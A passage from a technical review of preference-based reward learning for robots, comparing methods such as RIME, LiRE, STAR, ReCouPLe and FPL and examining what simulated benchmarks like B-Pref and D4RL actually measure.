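2. It uses the copy to predict the teacher's answers, by comparing the values of the first step in each clip.
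3. It adjusts the reward model in the direction that would have improved those predictions.
4. It trains the real critic and the policy with the adjusted rewards.

The prediction in the second step is:

P(A preferred) = exp Q(first step of A) / (exp Q(first step of A) + exp Q(first step of B))

Unlike an answer weight, this check can change the rewards of different steps by different amounts. It raises a step's reward if a higher value at that step would help the critic predict the answers. But the critic's value for a clip's first step estimates the reward the current policy would earn from there, and the recorded clip may show quite different behaviour.

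If gripper clips A and C begin with exactly the same reach, their first steps have the same value, and the prediction is 0.5 whatever happens later, so the check can't show whether to credit the hold or the drop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish good actions from bad ones within a trajectory.

MRN did clearly better than PEBBLE and SURF when there were few answers, for example with 100 answers for opening a window and 1,000 for opening a drawer. On walking and door opening, its advantage shrank as the number of answers rose from 100 to 2,000. This may be why Verma and Metcalf, who used the larger numbers of answers from SURF's experiments, found MRN no better than PEBBLE on arm tasks.

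### RIME: removing answers that look wrong

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, addressed wrong answers directly. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an answer that the reward model still predicts badly is more likely to be wrong. RIME keeps an answer if its loss is below this threshold:

threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5 · ρ + β · s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers RIME accepted at the last update, and s measures how much the losses vary. The factor β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter allows more disagreement at the start. RIME discards answers whose loss is above the threshold, but reverses those the model gives a probability below 0.001.

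This rule can remove the answer that would correct a mistake in credit. If ρ is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the threshold is 2.14 at first and 1.34 later. Under the mistaken "drop 2" reward, the correct answer "C over A" has a loss of 2.13, just under the early threshold, so the rule would keep it early in training and remove it later. If the reward for "drop" had reached 7, RIME would reverse the answer and train the model to prefer dropping.

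Cheng and colleagues recognise that selection errors can accumulate. To give the reward model a better start, they train it during PEBBLE's exploration phase to predict the exploration reward. This reward contains no information about the task, so it can't show which answers are right. But training the model this way lets the robot keep its critic as well as its policy, which reduces the drop in performance when the exploration phase ends.

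The table averages ten runs at each of five error rates, with up to 30 percent of answers wrong. The arm results are success rates in percent, and the others are returns.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 50 | 43 | 43 | 86 |
| Sweep into a hole | 19 | 16 | 15 | 52 |
| Hammer a nail | 26 | 11 | 6 | 42 |
| Two-legged walking | 692 | 211 | 537 | 838 |
| Running | 605 | 341 | 539 | 602 |
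| Four-legged walking | 209 | 126 | 140 | 416 |

SURF and MRN did worse than PEBBLE on every task. Both use the answers twice, so a wrong answer can harm training once through the usual loss and again through SURF's machine-made labels or MRN's check on the critic. RIME did much better than PEBBLE on five tasks and about as well on running. It remained competitive when the teacher made no mistakes.

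How much the filter and the better start each contributed depended on the task. When 30 percent of the answers were wrong, the filter alone raised success at pressing a button from 22 to 65 percent, and the full method reached 80 percent. On two-legged walking, the filter alone improved the return only slightly, from PEBBLE's 431 to 457, but the full method reached 741.

A simpler filter, which drops up to 30 percent of the answers, starting with those with the largest losses, reached 74 percent on the button task. However, that limit matched the true error rate, which nobody would know in practice.

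Filtering also doesn't remove the need for more answers. When 30 percent of the answers were wrong, a robot trained with RIME pressed the button in 39 percent of attempts after 10,000 answers and 80 percent after 20,000.

In one test, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 answers to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their answers disagreed with an expert-written reward, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. Some of those disagreements may reflect a different idea of a good backflip rather than mistakes.

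### LiRE: many comparisons from a ranked list

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, a method that gets more comparisons from each answer by building ranked lists of clips. The person compares a new clip with one in the middle of a list, then repeats this in the better or worse half, depending on the answer, until the new clip's place is found. If the person answers "equal", the two clips share a place.

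Adding an eighth clip to a ranked list of seven takes at most three answers and produces seven comparisons. With up to 100 answers per list, LiRE obtained about 11 comparisons per answer. The comparisons cover less variety, because LiRE used about one new clip for every two answers, while separate pairs use two new clips per answer.

These additional comparisons are only as reliable as the list. Suppose the eighth clip is better than all seven others, but the person wrongly places it below the middle one. Even if every later answer is right, four of the seven comparisons will be wrong.

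LiRE also assumes that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Its scripted teacher breaks this rule because it answers "equal" whenever two clips' totals differ by less than 12.5. If A, B and C have totals of 10, 20 and 30, the teacher calls A equal to B and B equal to C, but gives a preference between A and C.

Even a correct list gives less information about credit than you would expect from its number of comparisons. Any reward function that ranks C above A and A above B also ranks C above B. In the gripper example with all rewards at zero, adding the implied comparison "C over B" doubles every push but leaves their ratios unchanged. The advantage of lists may come mostly from comparing the same clip with several others, which connects answers that would be unrelated if the pairs were separate.

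LiRE also replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear score:

P(A preferred) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

All step rewards must be positive here. The change makes the learned rewards differ more at the high end, where the policy has to distinguish good behaviour from very good. Choi and colleagues tested lists and linear scores separately, with 500 answers from a scripted teacher. The table gives success rates in percent.

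| Task | Separate pairs, exponential | Lists, exponential | Separate pairs, linear | Lists, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 10 | 23 | 11 | 52 |
| dial-turn | 50 | 66 | 77 | 79 |
| lever-pull | 51 | 58 | 70 | 96 |

Both changes helped, and on dial-turn and lever-pull the linear score helped more than the lists. Over eight tasks, LiRE averaged 75 percent, compared with 40 for the standard reward model and 86 for the true reward. With 1,000 answers, LiRE rose to 83 percent but the standard model only to 44. So having too few answers can't fully explain why the standard model failed on these datasets.

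In tests with up to 30 percent wrong answers, LiRE lost less performance than training on separate pairs with the same linear score. On lever-pull, LiRE did better with 30 percent wrong answers than separate pairs did with none. Choi and colleagues plotted learned totals against true totals on box-close and found a closer match with lists. Because those totals cover whole clips, the plots don't show how the model divided the credit among the steps.

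### STAR: limits on confidence

At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, presented a method that nearly reverses SURF's approach. SURF's machine-made labels train the reward model to be more confident, while STAR limits its confidence. It replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, a technique called label smoothing. The strength of the push becomes:

push = (1 − ε) − p

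With ε = 0.1, an answer to which the model gives a probability p of 0.71 produces a push of 0.19 instead of 0.29. The push reaches zero when p is 0.9, where the gap between the totals is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the gap is larger than that, training narrows it. The effect resembles giving an answer less weight as the model fits it better, and it is again equal for every step in a clip.

STAR also trains a second, conservative critic that estimates values using only actions in the replay buffer. A penalty keeps the policy close to the actions to which this critic assigns the highest values, so the policy is less likely to exploit overestimates for untried actions.

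#### What the 34.8 and 29.7 percent gains measure

STAR's online gain of 34.8 percent is over MRN, across three arm tasks and three walking or running tasks. STAR averaged 0.941 and MRN 0.698, on a scale where 1 is SAC's performance under the true reward. An error-free scripted teacher gave all the answers. The other preference-based methods tested were PEBBLE and SURF, so the comparison included no online method newer than 2022.

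STAR's average on the arm tasks was 1.000, equal to SAC's. But a separate test of STAR's components gives success rates of only 65 percent for opening a window and 81 percent for sweeping. Either SAC did equally badly on these tasks or the two sets of results use different measures.

The offline gain of 29.7 percent is harder to trace. Bai and colleagues describe it as an improvement over state-of-the-art methods on the maze and locomotion tasks. Their results use the human answers collected by Kim and colleagues. DTR, the strongest competing method in those results, balances high returns against staying close to recorded behaviour. The last row averages the three groups.

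| Tasks | Preference Transformer | IPL | DTR | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 49.4 | 16.7 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Hopping and walking | 83.7 | 79.1 | 88.7 | 91.5 |
| Robosuite manipulation | 74.7 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| Average | 69.2 | 58.4 | 72.9 | 75.7 |

The figure matches STAR's gain over IPL across all three groups, including manipulation. Most of that gain comes from the maze, and IPL did better than STAR on manipulation. STAR's gain over DTR is only about 4 percent, with or without manipulation in the average.

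#### Smoothing and wrong answers

Both parts of STAR, label smoothing and the policy penalty, helped in its online component tests. With neither, the robot opened the window in 10 percent of attempts. Smoothing alone raised this to 41 percent, the penalty alone to 50 percent, and both together to 65 percent. In plots for window opening and running, the learned rewards also follow the true reward more closely over time with smoothing, though Bai and colleagues give no number for the match. Smoothing may help by keeping the model from exaggerating accidental differences between clips.

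Label smoothing is much less useful against wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues added it to PEBBLE with 30 percent of the answers reversed, and it made little difference on four tasks. The smoothing lowered the target for each answer from 1 to 0.95. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of only 0.1, smoothing reduces that answer's push on the model from 0.90 to 0.85, so the answer still does nearly as much damage. STAR's online results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with a careless teacher.

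### Combining answer weights with step weights

The gradient formula allows both kinds of weight at once, but their gains do not necessarily add together. Verma and Metcalf combined SURF with Hindsight PRIOR and got better results than with PEBBLE or SURF, but no real improvement over Hindsight PRIOR alone. SURF's labels come from the reward model, so they can repeat the way it already divides credit but contain no independent evidence about which steps mattered.

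LiRE and SPW may be a better match, because LiRE's questions link more clips and SPW's demonstration provides outside information about the steps. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods but did not combine them. Combining them would require choosing a scoring rule, since SPW uses the exponential Bradley-Terry formula and LiRE's best results depended on the linear one.

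## Does it help if the person also says why?

A person who prefers one clip to another may care about the robot's speed, its distance from an obstacle or the firmness of its grip. The answer alone does not show which of these features mattered, or at which moment. Three studies from 2026 add information about features to the comparisons, and all three report better rewards or policies from the same number of questions. There is much less evidence that this information also improves credit for single steps.

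### When two features always go together

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison, the arm picks up a large red box in one clip and a small blue box in the other, and the person prefers the clip with the large box. Later, the arm faces a large blue box and a small red one.

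Suppose the reward for picking up a box is the sum of one value for being large and another for being red. These three reward functions fit the training answers equally well but disagree about the new boxes:

| Value of "large" | Value of "red" | Probability of the person's answer in training | Probability of preferring the large blue box later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
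| 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Assigning credit perfectly to each step would not show whether the person's choice depended on size or colour, because the box is large and red at the same moment. Thousands more answers about the same two boxes would not show this either. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would, but a fixed dataset may not contain that pair.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, wrong answers and incomplete observations all made the mistakes worse. Policies trained on the mistaken rewards received high predicted rewards but low true ones.

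The simplest remedy is to ask the person. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving a simulated car and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. They modelled the second answer like this:

P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β · weight of f · difference in f between the clips)

The constant β is larger for people who answer more accurately. With β = 1, a person choosing between "size" and "colour" in the box example would name size with probability 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.12 under the third. One such answer can therefore distinguish reward functions that the original comparisons never could. In a lab study, people preferred the driving style learned this way to one learned from comparisons alone. But the method needs a list of features that people understand and a program can measure.

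### Adding a reason to each comparison

Hwang and colleagues accept reasons as ordinary sentences, such as "the cube is larger". In their method, ReCouPLe, a neural network turns each step into a list of numbers and adds up the lists over the clip. A language model, which stays fixed during training, turns the task description and the reason into lists of the same length. ReCouPLe then splits the clip's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it. Each part contributes to the reward:

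total reward = reward along the reason + remaining reward

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the reward along the reason only. The stricter of two versions also adds a penalty for any difference in the rest:

penalty = (remaining reward of A − remaining reward of B)²

If clip A has a reward of 2 along the reason and a remaining reward of 1, and clip B has 0 for both, the standard loss uses the full gap of 3. ReCouPLe fits the person's answer using only the gap of 2, and its penalty pushes the remaining gap of 1 towards zero. The looser version only encourages the gap along the reason to be larger than the remaining gap.

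The sentence alone can't make the network use size, because nothing in the loss connects the word "larger" to the cube's measured size. If the larger cube were always red, the network could represent redness along the direction of the reason and still fit every answer. The tests prevent this by using the same reason for several tasks with different colours. For instance, the larger cube is red when the arm has to pick it up but blue when the arm has to place it in a bin. ReCouPLe probably works largely by making the network learn a feature that explains the answers in all the tasks.

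#### Swapped colours

Hwang and colleagues built these tasks in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. A program generated 1,000 comparisons per task when the reward model received the exact state of the scene and 500 when it received camera images. After training, the researchers swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the preferred clip higher. The table averages these percentages over the tasks, with three runs each.

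| Method | State, 2 tasks | State, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Reasons as a simple extra loss | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

The strict version helped a great deal with images. But with exact states and four tasks, it was barely better than comparisons alone, perhaps because the tasks' conflicting colours already made colour a poor explanation. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the other rewards.

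#### A task without any answers

The second experiment tested transfer between Meta-World tasks. The reward model learned from 6,000 comparisons on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall. The researchers then tested it on picking up and placing the puck without a wall, a task that was not in its training data. The strict version ranked 66.3 percent of pairs correctly and the loose one 62.7 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for a model trained on comparisons alone.

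This improvement is modest, since guessing would give 50 percent and the test had only 100 pairs. On one training task, pushing past a wall, reasons lowered accuracy from 89 percent to 84 and 82 percent. The benefit was much larger when the researchers made the background colour match the preferences in training and then reversed the match. The loose version reached 79 and 90 percent on two pushing tasks, while comparisons alone gave 37 and 23 percent.

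A program wrote all the reasons. In the main ManiSkill tests, it attached the same true sentence to every comparison. In Meta-World, it chose from the components of the benchmark's reward, favouring those that contributed most to the difference between the clips. The study involved no people or physical robots, and real people may give vague or mistaken reasons.

### Comparing speed, care and cleanliness separately

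Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used people and a real robot arm in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. In their method, FPL, a person watches two complete attempts at a task and says which was better on each of several qualities, such as speed or hygiene. When a robot serves toast, for example, one attempt may use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, while the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. A single overall preference would not show what the person thought about the use of the fingers or the dropped toast.

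FPL trains a vision-language model to score an attempt on any quality, given its name:

score on a quality = sum over steps of g(images so far, name of the quality)

The Bradley-Terry loss compares the two attempts' scores on each quality separately. Because the model takes each quality's name as text input, it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

The policy then learns to imitate recorded attempts, with each attempt's scores written into the policy's instructions, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1". After training, the user asks for high scores. The robot makes new attempts, people compare them, and the cycle can repeat. The policy receives scores only for whole attempts, so FPL, like PAWS, does not need correct credit for single steps.

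#### Results on a real arm

The table shows success rates in percent, from 20 attempts per method on each task. "Overall comparisons" uses the same kind of policy as FPL, but people say only which attempt was better overall.

| Task | Copying demonstrations | Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | Overall comparisons | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68 | 65 | 77 | 94 |
| Serve toast | 15 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
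| Fold shorts | 10 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 33 | 29 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 34 | 75 |

The number of judgements does not explain FPL's lead. For the table and toast tasks, the researchers collected about five times as many pairs for the overall comparisons to give both methods roughly the same number of judgements. They did not fully match the numbers for folding shorts because that would have taken too long.

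The bowl task favours FPL by design, since users can direct only FPL's policy to a particular bowl. Without that task, FPL still does much better, averaging 73 percent against 39 percent for overall comparisons.

In simulation, FPL's advantage over overall comparisons depended on the task. When a robot had to put two objects into the correct containers in order, it succeeded in 84 percent of attempts with FPL and 79 percent with overall comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. In another task, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The recorded data contained fast attempts only for the left peg, but with FPL the robot still placed the nut on the correct peg quickly, finishing in 253 steps, compared with 392 with overall comparisons.

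The way FPL trains its policy also matters. When the researchers averaged the scores for all the qualities and used the result to weight the recorded attempts, the robot succeeded at the container task only 18 percent of the time.

The preferences were also less free than the name suggests, because people wrote their own qualities only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. For the other three real tasks, the researchers supplied the list of qualities.

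### Asking about features the person left unclear

The robot can also explain its questions. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a mug across a table, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this variation to detect features the person may have left unclear, then ask for more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, uses comparisons instead, so the person does not have to demonstrate the difficult feature again.

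Their reward is a weighted sum of known features. Before asking anything, the program adjusts what it learned from the demonstrations:

- It keeps the estimated weights for features that the person demonstrated consistently.
- It discards the estimates for unclear features and treats all their possible weights as equally plausible.
- It assumes weights near zero for features that a language model considers irrelevant.

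The program then chooses the question with the highest information gain, which will usually involve clips that differ in an unclear feature. A message names this feature and asks the person to focus on it. If there is only one, the program interprets the answer like this:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · w · (feature total in A − feature total in B)))

Here w is the unknown weight of the unclear feature, and β again measures how accurately the person answers. The other features do not appear in the formula, so a clip that tilts the mug slightly more can still provide useful information about the laptop.

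#### Where the 30.8 percent comes from

The simulated tests used two scenes in which a robot arm carried a utensil or a cup of coffee past a person and other objects. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of scene and unclear features and ran each one five times. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that each learned reward ranked highest.

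Without explanations, the adjusted starting point improved this score over standard question selection by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain in any combination was 30.8 percent, after four questions about a utensil when both its direction and its distance from the person were unclear.

Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When one feature was unclear, they helped at first but later made the learned reward worse. For example, the answers showed how the person felt about the laptop, but not how much that mattered compared with keeping the mug upright.

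#### The user study

Twelve people answered questions about the coffee task under four conditions: with the adjusted starting point, with explanations, with both, and with neither. In each condition, they answered ten questions for each of two unclear features. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward. They helped about equally on their own, and the combination worked best.

People also found the explained questions easier, and their rating of the workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But they did not significantly prefer the explanations overall. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

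The conditions were favourable because participants judged the clips by four goals the researchers had given them, a program provided the demonstrations, and the learning program did not have to identify the unclear feature itself. In the simulations, where it did have to, it sometimes discarded correct information about a feature it had learned well from the demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues also learned the rewards in simulation and then ran the best trajectories on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. With the adjusted starting point, the arm kept away from both the stove and a stand-in for a cat, whereas with standard question selection it passed closer to whichever of the two had been unclear.

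### Can a reason identify the moment?

A reason can help assign credit to particular steps if the features are known and a program can measure them at every step. In the earlier gripper example, the person preferred "reach, grasp, drop" to "reach, miss, miss". If they explained that the robot "got hold of the object", a program that could detect this would reward the grasp but not the drop. If they said that the robot "moved faster", this would narrow the possible rewards without showing which step earned the preference.

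ReCouPLe adds up the steps before comparing clips, so its main loss pushes the reward along the reason equally hard at every step rather than using the reason to locate a particular moment. This is harmless for "the cube is larger", which is true throughout the clip. For "lifts puck cleanly", one of the Meta-World reasons, the model still has to learn which steps contain the lift by comparing many clips. Hwang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked whole clips and how often the resulting policies succeeded, but they did not check the rewards for individual steps.

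Torne and colleagues plotted FPL's scores during one attempt at setting the table. The scores for the plates, cup and cutlery changed around when the robot placed each item. The reward learned from overall comparisons jumped near the end, when the robot was not completing anything important. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and the items to look for were already named in the qualities.

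*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) explicitly links a person's reasons to moments in the clip they preferred. A language model identifies the feature the person mentions, and a program finds the part of the clip where that feature is highest or lowest. Training then raises or lowers the reward there. In two simulated tasks, PREDILECT learned faster from 200 queries than the standard method did from 400.

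However, the rule can select the wrong moment. If a person says that a robot "kept its distance from people", the program looks for the moment when the distance was greatest. The robot may have been in an empty stretch of corridor then, even though the person was judging how it passed someone nearby.

People could instead mark the important steps themselves. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) added such marks to PEBBLE and tested them on three simulated robots with a scripted teacher and 700 comparisons. Learning was clearly faster only for the one-legged hopper.

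### Reasons or more questions?

The FPL study provides the best evidence from a real robot about human effort. Judging one quality took people a little over half as long as making an overall comparison, because they could judge several qualities after watching one pair of videos. At that rate, judging five qualities for one pair would take about 2.7 times as long as one overall comparison. With the number of judgements matched, people therefore spent more time on the overall comparisons, which still led to worse policies.

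Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons. On the picking task with swapped colours, accuracy was 73 percent with 200 comparisons that included reasons and 69 percent with 2,000 that did not. On the placing task, the figures were 75 and 77 percent. If people's reasons were as reliable as the program's, giving a reason could be worthwhile even if it took nearly ten times as long as a plain answer. But this applies to data designed to make plain answers ambiguous. A reason should add less where the features already vary independently.

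A person may not need to explain every answer. On the picking task, accuracy was 78 percent with reasons for a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons, 82 percent with reasons for all of them, and 60 percent with none.

Holk and colleagues gave 20 people the option of explaining their preferences about how a robot moved through a crowd, and the participants gave a reason for 61 percent of them. The policy learned from this feedback reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for a policy learned from another 20 people's comparisons without reasons. The language model correctly identified the features people mentioned in about 86 percent of cases but sometimes added one they had not mentioned.

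*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured the extra effort directly, although its 36 participants compared mushrooms rather than robots. People who described the important features did not take significantly longer than people who only chose a mushroom. People who compared every feature without describing which ones were important did take significantly longer. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

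Marking moments may also be quick enough to be practical. In *Grana* (2026), 12 annotators marked poorly executed parts of 100 recordings in about 1.4 minutes per minute of video. People in the 2017 experiments spent a similar amount of time relative to the length of the clips they compared. However, spotting a robot's mistakes may be easier than working out which moment decided one's own preference.

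## What do the simulated benchmarks measure?

Most results so far come from simulated robots, with a program comparing clips of their behaviour in place of a person. These tests measure how well a robot learns a task from a given number of comparisons. They rarely measure whether the reward model credits the right moments, and they can't show how people judge clips, because the program follows a rule that a researcher chose. On some datasets, a policy scores well even when the reward is wrong.

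### Meta-World and the other simulators

Most of the robot-arm results come from Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for one simulated arm. Some tasks, such as closing a door, need only a push, while others need a grasp or both a push and a grasp. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy's input at each step as a list of 39 numbers. Eighteen of them give the gripper's position and opening and the positions and orientations of up to two objects. Another 18 give the same information for the previous step, and the last three give the goal. The policy outputs four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close it.

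The reward is dense, meaning that it reflects partial progress at every step. In a pick-and-place task, for example, it rises as the gripper reaches the object, grasps it and carries it to the goal. The V2 version of the reward runs from 0 to 10 per step and reaches 10 when the task is solved. Success is a separate yes-or-no test, usually whether the object is within a few centimetres of its goal. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass this test.

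Three other simulators appear often in this research:

- The DeepMind Control Suite has simulated bodies that walk, run or balance. Each step earns at most 1, and an attempt lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000.
- Robosuite simulates robot arms. Researchers usually combine it with Robomimic, a collection of recordings in which people steered the arms by remote control.
- ManiSkill simulates manipulation, and its third version, from 2025, runs many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor. Hwang and colleagues used it for their colour-swapping tests, in which they knew the cause of every answer.

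### One evaluation from start to finish

The B-Pref benchmark's test of PEBBLE on sweeping an object into a hole shows how a typical evaluation works:

1. The arm explores for 10,000 steps without any questions.
2. Every 5,000 steps, the program selects 100 pairs of 25-step clips on which the ensemble's networks disagree.
3. The scripted teacher adds up the benchmark's reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. If the totals are 61.3 and 61.2, it still picks the first.
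4. PEBBLE refits the reward model, relabels the replay buffer and continues training the policy. The policy never receives the benchmark's reward.
5. The cycle repeats until the teacher has given 20,000 answers, which takes about a million steps.
6. The researchers run the trained policy and record how often it passes Meta-World's success test.
7. They repeat the whole procedure ten times with different random seeds and report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

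For walking tasks, where there is no success test, Lee and colleagues use a normalised score instead:

normalised return = (average return when learning from answers) / (average return when learning from the true reward)

If a robot earns a return of 720 after learning from answers and 900 after learning from the true reward, its normalised return is 0.8. Both returns use the benchmark's reward, so the score measures how well the answers replaced that reward, not whether a person would like the result. The difference matters because a walker could earn the maximum on one of these benchmarks while using only one leg.

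### Teachers that make mistakes

A perfect teacher is a poor stand-in for a person, so B-Pref includes five imperfect ones. All six teachers follow one formula with different settings:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (D(A) − D(B))))

Here D is a clip's total true reward, with each step counting γ times as much as the step after it. A larger β makes the teacher more consistent.

| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
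|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher total | β infinite, γ = 1 |
| Stoc (random) | sometimes picks the lower total, mostly when the totals are close | β = 1 |
| Mistake | reverses 10 percent of its answers | error rate 0.1 |
| Myopic (short-sighted) | gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | refuses to answer if both clips are poor | threshold |
| Equal (indifferent) | answers "equal" if the totals are close | threshold |

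Skip and Equal both use a threshold of a tenth of the average reward the current policy earns over the length of one clip. If a walking robot earns 600 in 1,000 steps, that is 30 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3. Skip discards a pair if neither clip's total reward reaches 3, and Equal labels two clips equal if their totals differ by less than 3. The threshold rises as the robot improves.

Wrong answers harmed learning the most. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and its on-policy rival learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were even more useful than Oracle. One possible reason is that Oracle must choose between clips that are almost equally good, and the standard loss then gives a difference of 0.1 the same weight as a difference of 10.

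Stoc errs more often when two clips have similar totals, but Mistake does not. Stoc picks the worse clip 27 percent of the time when the totals differ by 1, and less than 1 percent of the time when they differ by 5. Mistake gets 10 percent wrong in both cases. People are probably more like Stoc, since they are more likely to confuse similar clips, but they also misclick and lose concentration. B-Pref changes only one thing at a time, so none of its teachers has more than one human weakness.

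The same value of β can also produce simulated teachers with quite different accuracy. Two 25-step clips in Meta-World can differ by up to 250 in total reward, while two 50-step clips in the DeepMind Control Suite can differ by at most 50, so with β = 1 in both, Stoc will usually be more accurate on Meta-World. Results with Stoc therefore don't show which tasks are more sensitive to wrong answers.

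### What the scripted answers favour

The usual scripted teacher counts every step equally, as the standard reward model assumes. If a method with step weights does better in such a test, the weights may have added outside information, made training more stable or kept the scores on a better scale. These are real advantages, but they aren't evidence about how people judge clips, because the scripted teacher didn't base its answers on a few decisive moments.

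Gao and colleagues justify SPW's step weights partly with psychological research suggesting that people judge an experience by a few important moments. SPW's gains with scripted answers can't show whether people do this. Myopic comes closer to a suitable teacher for testing step weights, because it weights steps unequally by a known rule. A model that learns step weights from Myopic's answers should give more weight to the end of each clip.

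Adding up a dense reward can also produce answers that most people would not give. Suppose the arm holds an object near its goal throughout clip A and earns 5 at each of 25 steps, for a total of 125. In clip B, the arm spends 20 steps approaching and lifting the object, earning 2 per step, then solves the task and earns 10 at each of the last five steps, for a total of 90. The teacher prefers A because its total is higher, but many people would prefer B because the robot finished the job. The teacher favours clips that begin in a good position, even if the robot achieves nothing more in them.

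*PAWS* avoids this problem with a different teacher, which adds up the log-probabilities that an expert policy gives to the recorded actions. The expert learned with SAC, so these log-probabilities are proportional to the actions' advantages, as in CPL. The teacher therefore scores each action by how good it was in its situation, and would probably prefer clip B.

This choice favours PAWS in another way, because PAWS models a clip's quality as the sum of its advantages, which matches the rule that produced the answers. The standard reward model matches the usual teacher in the same way, but here a method based on total rewards has to fit answers that follow a different rule. This can't explain PAWS's whole lead, because CPL and the version of P-IQL in the same tests also model advantages, and PAWS beat both with 500 answers.

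The data may have helped PAWS more. The clips came from four stages in the training of a single policy, and the best stage also served as the teacher. On door opening, the four stages succeeded in 2, 41, 83 and 100 percent of attempts. The teacher will tend to prefer its own clips, so many of its answers probably reflect which stage made each clip, and whole-clip weights suit that. The teacher might also reject a skilful movement that it would never make itself.

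### When a policy succeeds without the right reward

A more basic problem with offline tests is that a policy can succeed by copying its dataset. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested for this in D4RL, a collection of stored datasets that includes many of the hopping, walking and maze tasks in earlier sections. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual. The table gives average returns over three runs.

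| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half-trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopping, replay buffer | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Running, half-trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Running, random policy | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

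On the first three datasets, a reward with no information about the task worked almost as well as the true one, and on both hopping datasets the constant average worked slightly better. A preference-based method could do well there without learning anything from the answers.

The algorithm in this test, advantage-weighted regression, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher advantages. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero, so the algorithm copies all the actions equally. This is behaviour cloning, which does well if the recorded behaviour is good. Behaviour cloning fails in the mazes because the data show a ball travelling to many places, and only the reward indicates which place is the goal.

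As in the Mountain Car example, a constant reward matters when attempts can end early. Hopping attempts usually end when the robot falls, so a positive constant rewards staying upright. This may be why the constant average did better than a reward of zero on those datasets.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that datasets of expert behaviour make a learned reward unnecessary, but their evidence for this is weaker. On expert running data, their algorithm scored only 468 with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on data from a half-trained policy. It evidently failed to learn from the expert data, so its equally poor scores with false rewards are little evidence that a learned reward is unnecessary.

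They recommend testing on random or varied data and built several tasks in which a policy can't succeed by copying the data. In one, the data were 1,000 random attempts at moving a cart with a pole attached. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the data, and for 111 steps under a policy trained on preferences for balancing. Another policy, trained from the same data to spin the pole counter-clockwise, did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the data. Scores like these depend on what the reward model learned.

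#### Does Meta-World have the same problem?

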